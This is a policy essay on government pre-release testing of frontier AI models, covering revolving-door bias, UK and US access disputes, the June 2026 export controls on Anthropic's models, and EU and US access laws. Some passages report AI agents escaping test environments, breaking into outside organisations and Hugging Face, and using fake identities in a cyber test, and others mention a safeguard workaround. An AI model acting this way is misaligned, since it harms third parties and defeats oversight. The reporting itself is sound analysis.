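This probably applies well to the search for flaws. A tester who breaks a model's safeguards in six hours has shown the lab a skill it would pay for, and the lab sees the result even if the public never does. It applies less well to publication. A lawyer gains from public victories, which a law firm can look up in court records, but a lab might prefer to hire a tester who reported a dozen flaws quietly. The hope of a job could therefore make testers search for flaws more aggressively but also make them more reluctant to publish what they find, and the SEC study can't rule that out.

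Evidence from patent examiners gives more support to the fear of capture. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann (2018) used records from the US Patent and Trademark Office, where some examiners leave to join firms that file patent applications. The office assigns applications to examiners more or less by chance within a technical field, so they could compare how different examiners treated similar applications. Examiners granted significantly more patents to the firms that later hired them. Much of this leniency extended to other firms they might have wanted to work for, and it was strongest in years when those firms were hiring. Other inventors cited these patents less, which suggests that the examiners had approved weaker applications.

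However, a patent examiner grants patents that can be worth a great deal of money, while the UK institute's staff have much less to give. Testers do resemble examiners in making many small judgements that few people review, such as whether to try one more line of attack. The study shows that officials can favour a future employer in judgements of this kind, perhaps without realising it.

The evidence from bank regulators points the other way again. In *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi (2014) collected a large sample of public CVs from people who had worked for American federal and state banking regulators. They compared moves between government and the private sector with the number of enforcement actions in each state. More regulators left when enforcement was intense, the opposite of what we would expect if banks were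 rewarding leniency with jobs. Lucca and colleagues thought this fitted a "regulatory schooling" explanation, in which strict and complicated rules make people who understand them more valuable to banks.

Schooling explains little about AI testing so far, because there are hardly any rules that a lab would hire someone to understand. It would matter more if Parliament gave the institute legal powers, because labs would then want former testers who knew how the law worked in practice. The study also counts flows of workers across whole states, so it can miss individual favours like those Tabakovic and Wollmann found.

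Credit-rating agencies are a closer match, although they are private companies. A rating agency publishes an opinion about whether a borrower will repay its debts, and it cannot fine or forbid anything. In *Revolving Doors on Wall Street*, Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia (2016) studied analysts who left rating agencies for companies they had been rating. They compared each analyst's rating of the future employer with other agencies' ratings of the same company at the same time. Before changing jobs, the analysts inflated their ratings of their future employers but not of other companies, so general leniency does not explain the inflation.

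This is the most worrying result for the UK institute, because it shows that bias can arise even when evaluators have no power to punish and can offer only a favourable opinion. Two differences make the risk smaller for the institute. A better rating directly lowers a company's borrowing costs, while praise from the institute helps a lab's reputation by an uncertain amount. Companies also usually pay the agencies that rate them, whereas taxpayers fund the institute.

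All four studies look mainly at where officials went next. The ties between the UK institute and the labs mostly come from people moving the other way, from a lab into government, which has been studied less. William Gormley's *A Test of the Revolving Door Hypothesis at the FCC* (1979) examined 1970s votes at the Federal Communications Commission, the American broadcasting regulator. Commissioners who had worked in broadcasting were more likely to side with the industry, but their political party mattered more. The commission had only seven seats, so a few individuals could have produced the pattern, but the study still gives some support to the worry about shared assumptions.

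The law gave these regulators their files, applications or inspections, so they didn't have to worry that a company would shut them out. Stock analysts at banks and brokers do, because they depend on company managers for information and can't demand it. William Mayew's *Evidence of Management Discrimination Among Analysts during Earnings Conference Calls* (2008) used transcripts of the calls in which managers discuss results and take questions. Analysts who had recommended the company's shares were more likely to get to ask a question. If labs treated testers the same way, every tester who wanted to see the next model would face pressure to please the lab. Banning testers from taking lab jobs would not remove that pressure, since it would also affect those who never intended to work for a lab.

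Researchers could adapt the rating-agency method to test for bias in AI evaluation, comparing what a departing tester reported about a future employer's models with what other testers found in the same models. This would require models that more than one group has tested, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which both the UK institute and Apollo Research tested. It would also require detailed published results from both testers and a record of where their staff went next, and outsiders so far have neither.

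## What happened when staff and governments changed

If early access rested mainly on friendships, labs should have shared less when their friends left government. Both countries have had enough turnover to test this. In Britain, Rishi Sunak lost office in July 2024, little more than a year after the heads of the labs promised him early access in Downing Street. Later that year the UK institute tested the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release, so the labs kept the promise better after he left than while he was prime minister.

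That was an easy test because Jade Leung and Geoffrey Irving stayed at the institute and the new government supported its work. The American centre has had much more disruptive changes.

### The American agreements under a new president

Three days after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, he revoked many of the Biden administration's measures on AI, Schwartz reported in *Trump's AI Agenda Collides With Reality*. Elizabeth Kelly left the US centre in February. She had directed the centre, which the Biden administration created, when it signed its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. In June the Commerce Department removed "safety" from the centre's name. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained at the time about "censorship and regulations" in the guise of national security, Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*.

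The labs kept sharing models despite these changes. In 2025 the centre got early access to ChatGPT Agent, in which it later found two serious flaws, and tested Anthropic's safeguards on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release. In June 2026 Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) cited "nearly two years" of work with the American government on pre-release testing. That dates the start of the collaboration to the summer of 2024, under Biden, and the paper mentions no break. Anthropic was in trouble with the government that month and had a reason to stress its good record, but the 2025 tests support its account.

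The centre renegotiated its two 2024 agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. On 5 May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced three more, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. This gave the centre agreements with five developers, up from two when Kelly left. Google DeepMind, which was not in the 2024 announcement, signed only after she left.

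NIST also reported that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with reduced safeguards or none, and the agreements allowed testing in classified settings. The total seems to include tests of models already on sale, so we can't use it to work out how often companies gave early access. Still, that many evaluations would be hard to reconcile with a serious loss of access.

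The written agreements probably made Kelly's departure less disruptive. The labs also had good reason to stay on good terms with one technical office in Washington while the rest of the government's AI policy was changing so fast. However, the engineers who talk to the labs during a test don't necessarily leave with a director, and the public record doesn't show how many of the centre's engineers stayed through 2025. Cooperation evidently didn't depend on the labs' acquaintance with Kelly, but their ties to the engineers may have survived and helped.

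### Collin Burns and Chris Fall

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose a director with much closer ties to the labs. Collin Burns had worked as a researcher at OpenAI and joined Anthropic's technical staff in December 2024. He lasted a few days at most. According to MeriTalk, which covers government technology, the Washington Post reported that officials asked him to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* reported that he held the job for four days. The Commerce Department gave Mitchell a milder account, saying it picked someone else while Burns was still onboarding. An official thanked him for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction.

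The two accounts differ on whether Burns had really started and why he had to leave. ABC News supports the Post on the first point, reporting that the government hired and then fired a director within days. The department gave no reason for his departure, so there is no official explanation to compare with the Post's. The Post's explanation also fits that spring's dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, then declared the company a "supply chain risk", and the two sides went to court.

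It's odd that the White House noticed Burns's history so late, because his LinkedIn profile listed it. Perhaps the officials who chose him saw his time at Anthropic as a qualification and those who removed him saw it as a reason to keep him out, but nobody has confirmed this.

The government still wanted Anthropic's models, and officials were repairing relations with the company in the same month that they dropped its former employee. Dario Amodei met Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, on 17 April, according to Tech Brew's *Washington just can’t quit Anthropic* (2026). The White House had considered an order to remove Anthropic from government systems entirely. But agencies began testing its Mythos model alongside other companies' best cyber models during the Pentagon dispute, as Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) reported.

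Burns was removed before he could build a working relationship between the centre and any lab, so his case doesn't show what happens when such a relationship is lost. It does show that Anthropic's willingness to share did not depend on having a friend in charge. The company let the American government test the safeguards on its next model, Fable 5, in the weeks before its June launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The case also suggests a risk in staffing a tester with former lab employees. Their connections may be useful while their old company is in favour, but can lead to their removal when it falls out with the government.

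Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, was not known to have worked at a frontier lab. He had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term and then spent nearly four years at MITRE, a research nonprofit. NIST announced the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI less than two weeks after news of his selection. He could hardly have negotiated them from scratch in that time, so his staff presumably did most of the negotiating. The companies were evidently willing to sign even though the centre's leadership had changed twice in a month.

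Fall resigned in July after three months, according to Axios' *Scoop*. A Commerce Department official said the appointment had always been temporary, although NIST's May announcement simply called him the director. Arvind Raman, who had become head of NIST on 30 June, took over as acting director. The department expected to name a permanent replacement within weeks but had not done so by early November.

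There is no sign that labs shared less with American testers after Fall left. In September, the Americans reportedly got access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 when the British did not. OpenAI had also asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, according to ABC News. That request suggests the company was not trying to keep testers out, although it may also prefer one well-funded federal tester to different rules in every state.

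### The White House takes a hand

The centre kept its access but lost some of its independence. In about April 2026, Lutnick invited the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the White House's national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, to help him manage the centre, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites The Information, a technology news site. In October The Information reported a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said the centre's leaders needed to be nearer to decisions about AI.

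Four weeks later ABC News carried an Associated Press report that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. It relied on two former government officials, who did not want to be named because they feared reprisals against current staff. The two reports differ on how formal the arrangement is, and all the sources are anonymous. But the reports draw on different people, some inside the government and some outside it, and agree on the direction of the change. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions.

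The centre has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform. Congress began asking why in August, but no one has publicly explained it. White House influence is one possible reason, since the halt came some months after Lutnick's invitation. The loss of two directors in quick succession could also have delayed the reports, and national security tests may produce fewer publishable results.

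Critics worry that the White House could soften or suppress findings to please technology companies. Others argue that a centre close to the president would have more influence and perhaps more money. There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a result, but such evidence would be hard to find without published reports. A lab may well be more willing to share a model with a tester that keeps its findings private, so access could improve while the public learns less from it.

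The change also affects whom a lab needs to know. Engineers at a standards agency tend to stay longer than presidential advisers, several of whom were leaving by June 2026. David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, two Silicon Valley figures, had designed much of the administration's AI policy. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* reported that Sacks had stepped back to join an advisory council, and that Krishnan and Thomas Lind, Cairncross's head of policy, were about to leave. Influence was passing to Lutnick, Bessent and Wiles, none of whom had made a career in AI. Bessent and Cairncross also disagreed over who should handle AI. Any lab that had built ties with the old team had to build new ones, and Anthropic had to do so during its worst dispute with the government so far.

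### The June 2026 export controls

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June 2026. Fable has strong safeguards and was meant for everyone, while Mythos has fewer and went only to a small group of trusted organisations that use it to defend computer systems. Researchers at Amazon, an Anthropic partner and investor, found a way around Fable's safeguards to make it identify weaknesses in software. On Thursday Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, called Bessent about the finding.

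On Friday the government used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from both models. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Lutnick had phoned Amodei at Trump's direction to say that a letter was coming. Amodei realised he would have to take the models offline and called back that night, and Lutnick told him that this was the goal.

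Officials mostly blamed Anthropic's manner. "They screwed us," one official said in Axios' *They screwed us*. The official said some people in the administration had argued for giving the company another chance and now regretted it. A source familiar with the administration's thinking said Anthropic had at first insisted Amazon's finding was "not a real issue" and refused to act on it. Officials also accused the company of failing to honour Trump's 2 June executive order on cyber security.

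Relations were already strained. A couple of weeks earlier, the administration had threatened export controls after learning that Anthropic had given Mythos to a foreign company that the White House said had direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party. After the shutdown, Anthropic publicly played down Amazon's report and enlisted a security expert whom the administration regarded as a "radical Democrat". The same source thought a change of attitude at the company might be enough to settle the matter, since perfect safeguards may be impossible.

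Anthropic gave a very different account. It said that the letter arrived at 5:21pm without details of the security concern, and that the government had given only spoken evidence of a narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Before the launch, the American government, the UK institute and private testers had together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities at once. Anthropic told Axios that the government had explicitly approved Fable's release. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to fix the problem, and said it had cut off the foreign company, a telecoms firm, without any threat.

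On the technical question, the evidence favours Anthropic. Amazon's report included one demonstration of how to exploit a weakness. Every model Anthropic tried, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce it. Anthropic ran those tests in its own defence, but outside security experts made a similar point in an open letter to the administration. A US official told Axios that the government had run its own tests but did not describe the results.

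The dispute lasted almost three weeks. Anthropic sent engineers to Washington to argue that it had already solved the problem, but the centre and the National Security Agency told them their changes weren't good enough, according to the US official. The company then trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, although it also interrupts harmless programming work more often. The government let some American organisations have Mythos 5 back on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

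Anthropic wrote that the centre's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This seems to conflict with the official's account that the centre kept demanding more fixes. Both could be true, since a tester can think a system is strong overall and still want a particular flaw fixed. A published report from the centre would have resolved the discrepancy.

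The government seems to have restricted Anthropic's models mainly because of a general fear of models that are good at hacking. It also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*), and no quarrel with OpenAI like the one with Anthropic has come to light. Anthropic's poor relations with the administration may explain why it got an order with immediate effect while OpenAI got a request. The government acted within about a day of Jassy's call, which left little time to ask whether the finding was serious. An official who trusted Amodei might have pressed for a few days to check.

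One personal connection does seem to have mattered, though it worked against the lab. Bessent did not oversee AI testing, but companies trusted him, and he was the official Jassy called. The centre had had a testing agreement with Anthropic since 2024, and the government had examined Fable's safeguards before launch. Both seem to have mattered less than a phone call from a chief executive to a cabinet member. Kelly had also joined Anthropic in 2025, but a former Biden administration official may not have been much help with this White House.

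New contacts helped to end the dispute. Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, spoke to Lutnick and Cairncross several times over the first weekend. A source told Axios that Brown had not replaced Amodei, but that he knew enough to go through the model's behaviour line by line with government specialists. He seems to have contributed mainly technical knowledge and authority within the company, so his role is weak evidence for the importance of personal ties.

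The government's testers came out of the dispute with more access than before, even though relations between Anthropic's leaders and the administration had broken down. Anthropic promised them expanded early access to any model that significantly advances abilities relevant to national security, and to its safeguards. It also promised to assign technical staff to work beside them during tests and to give them computing power for their research. In terms of the relational-contract formula, the government had used a legal power over exports to greatly increase what a lab would lose by skipping a test. That power has little to do with whether testers and engineers like each other.

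The episode was a bad sign for Britain. The order covered every foreign national, so as worded it applied to British testers too, regardless of what Anthropic wanted to share with them.

### Mythos 5.1 and the British testers

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to the UK institute. The model had relaxed safeguards and was open only to approved partners. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic had let similar American organisations test the model and that British officials feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American developers.

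For three weeks there was no public explanation. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) pointed out that in July the institute had reported that Mythos 5 used fake identities in a cyber test. Resentment over this finding could have made Anthropic reluctant to have the same testers back, but the company never linked the two events. It had also already admitted that its agents had escaped from test environments and broken into other organisations, so the institute's report added detail to an embarrassment that was already public.

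A better explanation appeared on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until American testers had finished with them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the request came from Cairncross's office and that a British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg. The aim was to secure American systems before partners saw the models, a reason also given in Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). A senior official said the government had followed this policy with every new frontier model, "because they're American companies".

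Politico wrote that Anthropic appeared to have agreed. We don't know whether the White House first asked before the launch on 1 September. But Anthropic's announcement supports this reading. It said that only "a set of U.S. organizations" could use Mythos 5.1 and that the company was working with the government to include international partners as quickly as possible. Anthropic had described the partial return of Mythos 5 in June in almost the same words. It may therefore have kept to the arrangement that ended the export controls, without making a separate decision about British testers.

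As far as anyone has reported, the request had no legal force. But three months earlier the same government had taken Anthropic's best models off the market in one evening, so refusing would have been risky for the company.

OpenAI's behaviour is harder to explain. The Cabinet Office told ITPro on about 9 September that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra "only last week", before its public release. So within days of each other, OpenAI shared its most powerful model with the British and Anthropic did not. If the policy really covered every new model, American testers may have finished with GPT-6 Astra in time for the British to test it. OpenAI was also preparing its model for general release, while Mythos 5.1 was a restricted version that had weaker safeguards and was more dangerous to send abroad. And Anthropic had more reason than OpenAI to avoid another fight.

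The difference also fits the theory that personal ties secure access. Leung, the institute's vice-chair, came from OpenAI, and none of the institute's known leaders came from Anthropic. But nobody has reported that she played any part, and by late September the White House had asked OpenAI to hold back its new models as well. Anthropic also had British connections. Sunak advised it, his former chief of staff worked for it, and it announced Matt Clifford's appointment the day after the launch of Mythos 5.1.

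The British government responded mildly. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, acknowledged that it did not have access to Anthropic's model. The Cabinet Office said the institute still worked closely with its partners, "including Anthropic", and would keep testing the most advanced models. An angrier statement might have left Anthropic unable to satisfy two governments at once, and Britain had no power to back it up.

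This was probably not the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests, although ITPro said it was. Anthropic seems to have released Claude 3 in March 2024 without a British test, though reports of this were disputed, and it may have done the same with other models since.

The Claude 3 case differs from the Mythos 5.1 case in an important way, though, because in early 2024 the labs and the institute were still working out how pre-release testing should happen, and the company had not yet begun to keep its promise. By September 2026 the company had given the institute at least five models or sets of safeguards before their general release, most recently Fable's in June. With Mythos 5.1 it interrupted this established practice, apparently because its own government asked it to.

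On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had changed its mind. American developers could again give Britain early access without getting into trouble at home, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) adds that the decision followed behind-the-scenes lobbying by AI minister Kanishka Narayan and covered Google DeepMind as well as OpenAI and Anthropic.

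Narayan may deserve the credit, but there are other possible causes. The administration was becoming less hostile to safety measures in general, and two days earlier its new AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents. American testers may also have finished the reviews that the White House wanted done first.

The reversal came 17 days after Politico's story, but almost six weeks after the launch of Mythos 5.1. It only allowed the labs to share their models with the institute again. A British minister said the next day that early testing would continue, but the October reports do not name any model that the institute received as a result, so it is unclear whether it ever got Mythos 5.1.

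### Which breaks a friend could have prevented

None of these interruptions followed the departure of someone whose friendships had kept access open. Irving's departure is the closest case. He was leaving the UK institute around the time it missed early access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, and by October Butcher was calling him a former chief scientist. But he had come from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, not Anthropic.

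The institute's loss of access to Mythos 5.1 was almost certainly political. The White House gave a reason that applied to all American labs and all foreign partners, so even a close friend of the institute inside Anthropic could have done little to prevent it. Access returned when the White House changed its position, and the minister who reportedly helped to change it was lobbying the US government rather than Anthropic.

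The June dispute had more mixed causes. The decision to restrict powerful cyber models was political and also affected OpenAI, but distrust of Anthropic's leaders probably made the order harsher and more sudden. Better relations might have shortened the company's three weeks offline. But the dispute hurt customers, while the American testers gained access. Burns's removal was different because, on the most plausible account, a personal tie was the reason for it.

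This evidence is better at ruling out large effects than small ones. When a well-connected tester leaves, the institute may hear about the next model a week later than before, or wait longer for an answer to a technical question. Nobody would announce these delays, and they would not appear in a list of the models each government tested.

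## Laws that let a government demand access

When the UK institute lost early access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, it had no law it could use to demand access. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to order a developer to give testers access to a general-purpose AI model, and to fine the company if it refuses. This power comes from the AI Act, a 2024 law that covers any company offering such models in the EU, wherever it is based.

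### What the EU can demand

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, usually starts by asking for documents. Article 91 of the Act lets it demand information from a developer. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls this power the foundation of enforcement, because the office can't judge whether a company is complying unless it knows what the company's models can do and how they were trained.

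The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the office test a model itself. The office can do this to check whether a company is obeying the Act, if the company's answers under Article 91 don't settle the matter. It can also test a model to investigate a systemic risk, which means a risk from the most capable models that could do serious damage across the EU. A panel of independent scientists can prompt such an investigation by sending the office a formal alert. Before testing a model, the office must consult a board of representatives from the EU's national governments, but it doesn't need their consent.

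The Commission can leave the test to the office or appoint outside experts to run it. Its request for access must state the legal basis, the reasons, a deadline and the fine for refusing. Before the Commission sends a request, the office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company about the company's own tests and safeguards, so a company that cooperates early may never receive a formal demand.

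Article 92 mentions access through a programming interface or "further appropriate technical means", including source code. Source code reveals little about what a large model can do, since its abilities depend mostly on its weights. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which the European Commission adopted in July 2026, is much more specific. Testers may get access to the weights, the computers that host the model, and everything the company's own employees can see. They may also inspect and change the model's internal state while it runs. The access has to suit the purpose of the test, but the company may not hamper testers with technical limits, and the Commission can set a minimum speed and volume of queries.

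The Commission can therefore demand the weights that the labs refused to give British officials in 2023. It can also make a company switch off any logging that would let the company follow the testers' work, something the British had to negotiate. On paper, the EU can demand deeper access than the UK institute is publicly known to have obtained through goodwill.

The July regulation also requires the Commission, before appointing an outside expert, to consider whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, and whether the expert has had a contract with any developer in at least the past 12 months. Experts must declare their interests. A developer can object to an expert, but the Commission may dismiss the expert on those grounds only if the objection clearly proves that the expert lacks independence or another required quality.

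The Commission weighs these factors, but they are not outright bans. Someone who left a lab two years earlier could probably still test its models. But Geoffrey Irving, who officially started at the UK institute four months after he left Google DeepMind, would have had to explain his recent employment there. A private evaluator that regularly works for labs under contract would also have to explain those ties. That could be awkward for the Commission, because those evaluators have the most experience. The rules apply to outside experts, not to the AI Office's own employees.

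### What happens when a company refuses

Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a company that refuses access, ignores a request for information or gives misleading answers. The maximum is 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

Collecting a fine would take a while. The Commission has to open proceedings, send the company its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply. The company can ask to see the Commission's file and can challenge any fine in the EU's Court of Justice. The Commission has five years from the offence to impose a fine, and that period restarts with each new step in the investigation, up to a limit of ten years. A fine also doesn't give testers access to the model, so a lab in a hurry could launch without providing access and accept the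 fine as a business expense to be paid later.

The Commission's powers over the product itself are probably more frightening. Article 93 lets it require a company to comply with the Act, to reduce a serious risk that a test has uncovered, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the company offers to fix a problem, the Commission can make that offer legally binding.

In urgent cases, the July regulation allows the Commission to order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the European market, before it opens proceedings. The Commission must see a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. It needs only prima facie evidence, not full proof, that the company has broken the Act. Refusing a test might itself provide that evidence, since Article 92 obliges companies to provide access, but the Commission would still have to show the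 urgent risk, perhaps without having examined the model.

### Whether the power reaches an unreleased model

All of this applies to a "general-purpose AI model". The Act's definition of that term, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Read literally, the definition puts a finished model that a lab is still testing the week before launch outside the Act, so the Commission can't order the lab to provide access to it.

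Three arguments support a broader reading. A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the Act's threshold for systemic risk, and it can learn this before releasing the model. The Commission's power to keep a model off the market would also be odd if it applied only to models already on the market. A lab whose employees use an unreleased model for their everyday work is arguably doing more with it than research or prototyping.

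The narrower reading still looks stronger. A duty to notify officials does not require a lab to let them test, and the Commission could use its interim power to halt further sales of a model that is already out. The Commission also cannot widen the Act through an implementing regulation. A lab can avoid the question by not offering a model in Europe. Anthropic at first gave Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, so the model was probably not on the EU market.

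If that is right, the EU's legal right to access begins roughly when the UK institute's early access ends. The Commission could test a model more deeply than the UK institute does, but only after customers have it.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI partly fills the gap. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce the risks from those models, and signing the code is one way to show that they do. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it in 2025, while Meta declined. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test these models before release, in addition to their own tests. They may skip the independent evaluation if the model is no riskier than one they have already shown to be safe, or if they searched for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one.

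But the company chooses the evaluator, so a lab may satisfy the code with testers it already knows. Neither the AI Office nor the UK institute has a right to be chosen. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* adds that the code calls for "appropriate access" without defining it, and that labs are reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator.

### How the EU has used its powers so far

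By early December 2026 the Commission had only asked questions. It asked them after two incidents that summer. In one, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In the other, an Anthropic model got into the systems of three outside organisations.

Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said in October that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The requests covered security, monitoring and external evaluation, so the Commission has at least asked labs about their outside testers. Euronews reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients. Both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office had judged the documents insufficient.

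Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month or be delayed until January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Nobody has reported a test under Article 92.

The case could settle whether the Act covers labs' internal testing. Both incidents happened while the labs were testing their models, and lawyers told reporters in October that the research exemption puts such testing outside the Commission's authority. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the Commission takes that view and the courts agree, the Commission would have a much stronger argument for demanding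 access to models before release.

### California and New York

American states have also passed laws on frontier models, but these mostly cover what companies must disclose. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report that includes their risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They must report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. They must also regularly send the office summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

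New York's RAISE Act is similar and takes effect in January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, and penalties will rise to $3 million for repeat violations. New York is also setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee the developers.

Neither law gives officials a right to test a model. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes California's approach as trusting companies to manage risks and disclose their evidence while government bodies verify their claims. "Verify" overstates the state's role, because it has to rely on company reports, incident notices and whistleblowers. The report concludes that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

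Disclosure could still affect access indirectly. Under SB 53, a large developer must describe the role of outside evaluators when it releases a model, rather than weeks later as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it may not have to name the evaluators. A developer that skips outside testing now has to reveal this on launch day, when journalists are paying the most attention.

Ties between labs and officials also persist when a legislature gets involved. Michael Chen, who helped write the California report, has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' reports. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who also helped write it, has since joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who was on the report's advisory group, now works for OpenAI.

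### The federal government's voluntary framework

Donald Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 comes closer to early access than the state laws do, but participation is voluntary. Developers can give the federal government up to 30 days with a powerful new model before its release. The White House first proposed 90 days, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. It called off a signing ceremony on 21 May over concerns that the order could make American companies less competitive, and Trump signed the shorter version in private. The law firm Alston & Bird notes that the order expressly disclaims any authority to create licences, permits or advance approval for AI models.

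Thirty days is generous for this field, since it includes about 21 working days and the EU code's standard is 20, but it is a maximum. The law firm Skadden, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026), advised developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for the full 30 days.

The framework covers less than the EU's rules. Its tests measure how well a model can hack (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*), whereas the UK institute also examines biological and chemical risks. The National Security Agency runs classified benchmarks to decide which models qualify, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026). The threshold is also secret, so outsiders can't tell whether a company that gave no early access declined to take part or had a model that fell below the threshold. RUSI contrasts this with the EU,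 whose powers at least have a published legal basis.

*白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, gives the most detailed account of the August framework. On 4 August, representatives of more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, went to the White House to review the text. Officials showed the details only to those companies and told them that the tests would not cover open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. A White House official had said the day before that the framework was complete, but attendees were still discussing whether they needed another meeting to settle the details.

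The framework may not be fully voluntary in practice. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, called it a system of "soft compliance" and argued that a company can't realistically refuse once the White House decides its model threatens national security. The export controls on Anthropic's models in June support her view, and companies can't easily predict when the government will use such powers again. Five Democratic senators objected to this before the August meeting and asked the White House to explain its criteria and work with Congress on public rules.

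In late September, Trump and six AI companies signed another voluntary agreement, this one on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

### Proposals to make testing compulsory

Any duty to accept federal testers would have to come from Congress, and the companies disagree about what Congress should do. OpenAI wants a national security standard that replaces the states' separate laws. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, suggested that California, New York and Illinois pass similar laws first and that Congress then adopt them nationwide. Google proposed an independent body, with industry support and federal supervision, to check voluntary safety audits. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, which favour open-weight models, have opposed early restrictions on models themselves. House members from both parties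 have proposed the FRONTIER Act, and in June the law firm Pillsbury reported a bipartisan draft that would create federal rules and temporarily override some state AI laws.

Anthropic has proposed the most extensive government powers. On 30 November its chief executive outlined a law on frontier models in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) sets out the details. Government agencies, or private testers they license, would have to test each frontier model for risks in biology and cyber security, for loss of control and for other threats to national security. The government could block a model's release if the risk to the public was unacceptable. It could also stop a lab from training a model or using it internally. Amodei wants a defined administrative process for these decisions to prevent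 "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls", which seems to refer to what happened to his company in June.

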